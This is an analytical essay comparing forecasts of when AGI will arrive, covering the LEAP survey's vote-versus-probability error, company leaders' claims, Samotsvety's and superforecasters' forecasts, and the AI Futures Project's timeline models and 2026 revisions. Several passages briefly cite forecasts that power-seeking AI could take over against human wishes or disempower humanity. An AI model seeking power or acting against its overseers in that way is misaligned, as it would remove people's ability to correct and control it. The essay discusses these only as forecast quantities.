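Many forecasters who expected slow change thought that regulation, habit and unforeseen bottlenecks outside the laboratory would delay any large effect of AI. One, adapting an old saying, said that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". An expert can accept everything a machine learning researcher says about capabilities and still hold this view.

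### Predicted votes reported as probabilities

One of LEAP's best-known results came from a confusing question. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each description as the best match. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, but the first version of the white paper reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

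These are different quantities, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to recognize it if it comes, and 10% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The share of votes they should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

The institute scores this question by squared error, which makes 26% their best answer even though they believe 20%. Someone who is sure progress will be moderate but thinks a quarter of the panel will always say "rapid" would answer 25%.

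Few people are likely to have done this sum in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question, and nobody knows how many others did. The institute corrected its report's wording after titotal and another forum user raised the problem. The institute still defended asking about votes, because a panel's vote can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". A commenter on the post added that even the slow scenario has robots unloading dishwashers in some homes, which could have pushed everyone's answers upwards.

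The mistake affects one of 18 questions and barely changes the comparison of professions. The AGI question in the eighth wave also depends on the panel's future opinion, but participants gave a real probability that a majority would agree. Their dates may still be a little later than when they expect AGI itself, since a panel could take time to recognize it.

The institute's short summaries can mislead in other ways too. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that a blog post about the fifth wave made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter.

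### The gap with company leaders

Experts and superforecasters now give similar dates for AGI, but the people who run AI companies give much earlier ones. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. In August 2025 Hassabis said AGI might come in five to ten years, possibly at the lower end of that range. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has claimed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is "in sight".

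The superforecasters' date of 2047 is 12 years after the latest date Hassabis mentioned and 20 years after Amodei's. LEAP's definition explains some of the difference, because it includes a limit on cost and covers every non-physical occupation, while the leaders were speaking loosely. If framing can move a date by ten to fifteen years, as Sarma and colleagues say, it could explain the gap with Hassabis but not the full gap with Amodei.

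Technical knowledge probably doesn't explain the rest. If working on AI led people to forecast dates like the leaders', company staff on the panel should have expected clearly faster progress than economists did, but Murphy and colleagues found no such pattern. The rest may instead come from something particular to the leaders, such as their need to attract investors or the beliefs that led them to start AI companies.

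But only 20 of the experts, or 6%, came from the five leading companies. About 18% of the people the institute first invited worked at top AI laboratories, compared with 8% of those who responded. Weighting makes each respondent from these laboratories count for about twice as much, but it can't recover the opinions of colleagues who declined. The people most convinced that AGI will arrive early may well have declined because they were too busy working on it to fill in a monthly survey for $167.

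The leaders and the panel also disagree about the economy. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could push overall unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Both forecasts depend on how quickly employers reorganize their work, and the panel's economists can claim at least as much expertise on that subject as anyone who trains models.

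## Forecasters with both a track record and knowledge of AI

LEAP compares superforecasters with people from technical professions. A more direct test would compare good forecasters who know about AI with good forecasters who don't. If ignorance of machine learning leads superforecasters to predict AGI too late, good forecasters who have studied AI should give earlier dates, and most of them do. However, some may have chosen to study AI because they already expected AGI soon.

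### Samotsvety's record

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started the forecasting group Samotsvety as a team in the Foretell tournament, which later became INFER. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists 16 members, half of them superforecasters. One was a doctoral student in machine learning, and others came from medicine, finance, philosophy and economics.

Samotsvety won the tournament in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 its relative score, where lower is better, was −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for the tournament's own "Pro Forecasters". On Good Judgment Open, the 12 members with published Brier scores had scores 18% to 37% below the median.

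Their knowledge of AI was less impressive. Samotsvety (2022) estimates that about five members had some expertise. Lifland, for example, had done some research on the robustness of AI models as an undergraduate and then worked at Ought, a nonprofit research lab that applied AI to reasoning. Most members had read or skimmed a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems might seek power, and they discussed it over a few weekly meetings. This was serious preparation for a forecast, but it didn't give them experience building models.

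In September 2022, 11 members forecast AGI. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. A probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), and the combined odds of n forecasters are

(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

If one person says 1% and another 50%, this method gives about 9%, while a plain average gives 25.5%. This method therefore gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. In Samotsvety's next forecast, in January 2023, the two methods gave almost the same results.

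### Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters

For the January forecast, Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that can pass a Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine. The machine's human rivals have better general knowledge than 95% of the population and can consult experts. To pass, the system must convince at least half of the judges that it is more human than at least a third of these rivals. Members were to follow the spirit of this definition and ignore awkward edge cases.

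The table compares the forecasts of the eight members who took part with those the XPT's superforecasters made three months earlier. The superforecasters' probabilities come from the question about Bostrom, and their median year comes from the question about advanced AI.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, average | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 |
| Samotsvety, lowest to highest | 20–40% | 44–75% | 67–93% | 2034–2060 |
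| XPT superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |

The questions don't match exactly. Someone could expect AI to pass Samotsvety's test by 2050 and still doubt that Bostrom would call it AGI. The XPT's definition of advanced AI also required it to learn an Atari game. The XPT closed a month before ChatGPT came out, while Samotsvety's members had been able to use ChatGPT for weeks when they made their forecasts.

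Samotsvety's September forecast allows a closer comparison because it used nearly the same definition of AGI as the survey after the XPT, namely AI that can cheaply and fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. Samotsvety gave this a 32% chance within 20 years. According to Hadshar, the XPT's superforecasters gave it 13% by 2070, more than twice as far away. The difference in wording is too small to explain much of this gap, and ChatGPT's release can't explain it, because Samotsvety answered before the release and the superforecasters answered between November 2022 and February 2023.

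Some Samotsvety members gave weight to Laplace's law, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If AGI has not arrived in any of n years, its chance of arriving within the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). There had been 67 such years by the end of 2022, counting from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference. The rule then gives AGI about an 11% chance of arriving by 2030, 29% by 2050 and 53% by 2100.

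Samotsvety's forecasts were well above all three of the rule's figures. The superforecasters gave forecasts below the rule's figures for 2030 and 2050 but above its figure for 2100, so they were evidently not just applying a cautious rule to an unfamiliar subject. They thought AGI was likely this century but not close, though doubts about what Bostrom would say may account for some of the 1%.

### The AI Futures Project

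Lifland's forecasts are the nearest thing to a later update from Samotsvety. He now works at the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. He ranks first in INFER's all-time standings, and he has won one Metaculus tournament and come second in another.

Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2019 review of the Good Judgment Project's methods, has more experience inside the industry. He worked on forecasting and on tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in 2024. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that he refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing the company, at the risk of losing about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later let him keep them. Money is therefore a weak explanation for the early dates he forecasts, although he now has a reputation for such forecasts to protect.

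That reputation comes largely from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario its authors presented as their best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI. Lifland says in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because AGI can't arrive before today but could arrive very late.

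### How the model reaches a date

The project's model first forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute such a system needs and when developers will reach that amount. Nobody can observe the requirement, so the project infers it in three ways.

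The original method uses METR's time horizons. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, and his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the Mythos result of 3.1 hours in May 2026 was 9.3 doublings short of the new threshold. Those doublings would take until the summer of 2030 at 5.5 months each, or until mid-2029 at four months each. At the four-month rate, tripling the threshold would add about six months. The full model can give earlier dates because it lets AI speed up its own development.

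Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call the weaknesses of this method huge, since nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any would. They prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. In the simplest version, the part above 1 doubles at a constant rate, so the time until an automated coder arrives is

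d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)),

where u is today's uplift, U the uplift an automated coder would provide and d the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates in August 2026 were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The next table keeps his other two estimates and varies only today's uplift.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's follow-up trial | Spring 2030 |
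| 1.2 | High end of the same trial | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

The difference of two and a half years depends on whether one believes a trial that probably understated the gain or employees who probably overstated it, and knowing how models work doesn't settle which to believe.

The last method relates the leading company's revenue to the capability of its models, then extrapolates to the revenue that a company with an automated coder might earn. Each author decides how much weight to give each method and adjusts the result by judgement. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found encouraging, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same person chose the parameters for all three. The authors concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland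 had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his own numbers for it.

### The revisions of 2026

Every change in the authors' medians during the year was towards an earlier date.

| | Start of 2026 | April | August | 80% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
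| Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and data, yet their August medians are more than two years apart. Lifland also gives a 10% chance that an automated coder won't arrive by October 2070. He sets his dates later than the model's to allow for unnoticed mistakes, much as a superforecaster might. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible. The XPT's superforecasters allowed for wars and regulation, so the two groups differ partly for reasons unrelated to technology.

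Three months later the forecasters moved much further. METR had investigated Anthropic and estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%.

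All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is a harder milestone than an automated coder. A company with one would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In under three months, Lifland went from a median of 2030 for the easier milestone to 2027 for the harder one. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

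One of their methods kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In these, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. But few of the simulated futures in the August forecasts met that condition, so the result relies on unusual runs of a model that had just failed, and the authors haven't worked out why it failed. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

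Other informed observers were more cautious. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check a crucial part of the argument. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

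### Grading AI 2027

The project regularly compares events with its scenario. Its estimate of the real pace rose from about 65% of the scenario's to between 70% and 90% in August. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. By November, the team thought AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

These grades combine very different measures. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while coding uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In reply, a defender of the scenario pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Uplift fell short partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario.

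The November grade concerns AI's effect on research. Coding uplift, a closely related measure, had been far behind. Either AI's effect on research grew extremely fast within the year, or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong. A forecaster who relied on the overall percentage would have missed both possibilities.

### Forecasters who expect slower progress

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks repeated forecasts by researchers its author thinks have the best track records, though it gives no scores to support this. Tracking the same people helps because a group's median can move when different people answer, even if nobody changes their mind, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* explains.

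Most of these researchers moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. One exception was Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI who later co-founded Mechanize with Ege Erdil. Erdil is also on the chart and expects AGI to take decades. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their dates moved them earlier again. People who simply wanted AGI to be near would probably not have made the 2025 revisions.

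Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is another informed forecaster who has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had taken seriously the possibility that AI would have a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Progress that year was only somewhat faster than before, and AI passed eight hours about six months after August. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's estimate.

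Samotsvety's members also disagreed more than their average suggests. Two of the eight had medians of 2050 and 2060, so at least one informed forecaster agreed with the XPT's superforecasters about the date.

### Knowledge or self-selection

Samotsvety warned that members who found AI important might have been more likely to take part. 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, also notes that Samotsvety's members were selected for their interest in AI, compared with superforecasters.

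Self-selection could explain the whole gap. In the survey after the XPT, about 20 of 78 superforecasters (26%) gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance. That is more than enough people to fill a group like Samotsvety, even if learning about AI changed no one's forecast. But Samotsvety recruited mostly for accuracy and sensible comments, and also took in some people its members already knew, so it probably didn't select that strongly for views on AI.

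Lifland tried to measure one kind of selection by recalculating the September 2022 results for the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined.

| | All 11 members | The five |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |
| AI takes over against human wishes by 2100 | 25% | 14% |

Prior involvement affected fears about AI much more than forecasts of when AGI would arrive. The five still thought AGI within 20 years was twice as likely as the XPT's superforecasters thought it was by 2070. However, only three people's answers remain after dropping the highest and lowest, and some of the five had become more involved in the movement since joining. All five had also spent time in a group that talked a lot about AI.

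The ideal experiment would teach machine learning to a random half of a group of skilled forecasters with no particular interest in AI, then compare the two halves' forecast dates. Samotsvety's history provides only weak evidence. Lifland expected his colleagues to be very sceptical of Carlsmith's report, but almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070. This suggests that study can change good forecasters' minds, but the report Samotsvety's forecasters had studied argued for one side, and their earlier estimates are unknown.

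Nearly the same members forecast AGI in September 2022 and January 2023. Their probability of AGI by late 2042 rose from 32% to roughly 50%. They attributed the change to spending more time on the subject, using the latest systems more and relying less on rules such as Laplace's law. This is what one would expect if learning more about AI leads forecasters to predict earlier dates, but the definition of AGI had also changed, from transforming the economy to passing a Turing test, and ChatGPT had come out between the two forecasts.

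In the adversarial collaboration, by contrast, the sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, typically spent 80 hours on AI risk and barely changed their estimates. That is probably more time than many Samotsvety members had spent on Carlsmith's report. The sceptics were forecasting catastrophe rather than AGI, but if study alone were decisive, they should have moved more. People's initial beliefs seem to affect what they learn from the same arguments.

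Effort may matter as much as knowledge. In the discussion beneath *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, Lifland argued that his group was better than superforecasters in general. One superforecaster agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, because they have little incentive to study every question deeply. The same person thought that Samotsvety was less diverse and combined its forecasts more crudely, but that careful effort mattered more. Lifland said he would welcome a tournament between the groups.

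Self-selection doesn't show that a group is wrong. The self-selected forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis did well on most of the 2025 benchmarks, and Samotsvety's one scored AI forecast in Steinhardt's contest was much too low. So interest in AI has not reliably led forecasters to expect too much of it, at least over a year or two.

### What a short-range record can support

Most of Samotsvety's record comes from questions about politics and technology that resolved within 12 months. This shows that its members handle probabilities well, and parts of an AGI forecast resemble the questions they had practised on. In January 2023 they thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Their experience with geopolitics is directly relevant to that judgement, but much less relevant to judging how capable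 a model must be to replace a programmer. The AI Futures Project's November revision suggests that even forecasters who study this full time can be badly surprised within three months.

Whether AGI arrives by 2030 will also be only one result. Suppose Samotsvety's 31% and the superforecasters' 1% had been answers to the same question. AGI arriving by then would favour Samotsvety by 31 to 1. If it didn't arrive, that would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 69, or about 1.4 to 1, because Samotsvety also thought AGI would probably take longer.
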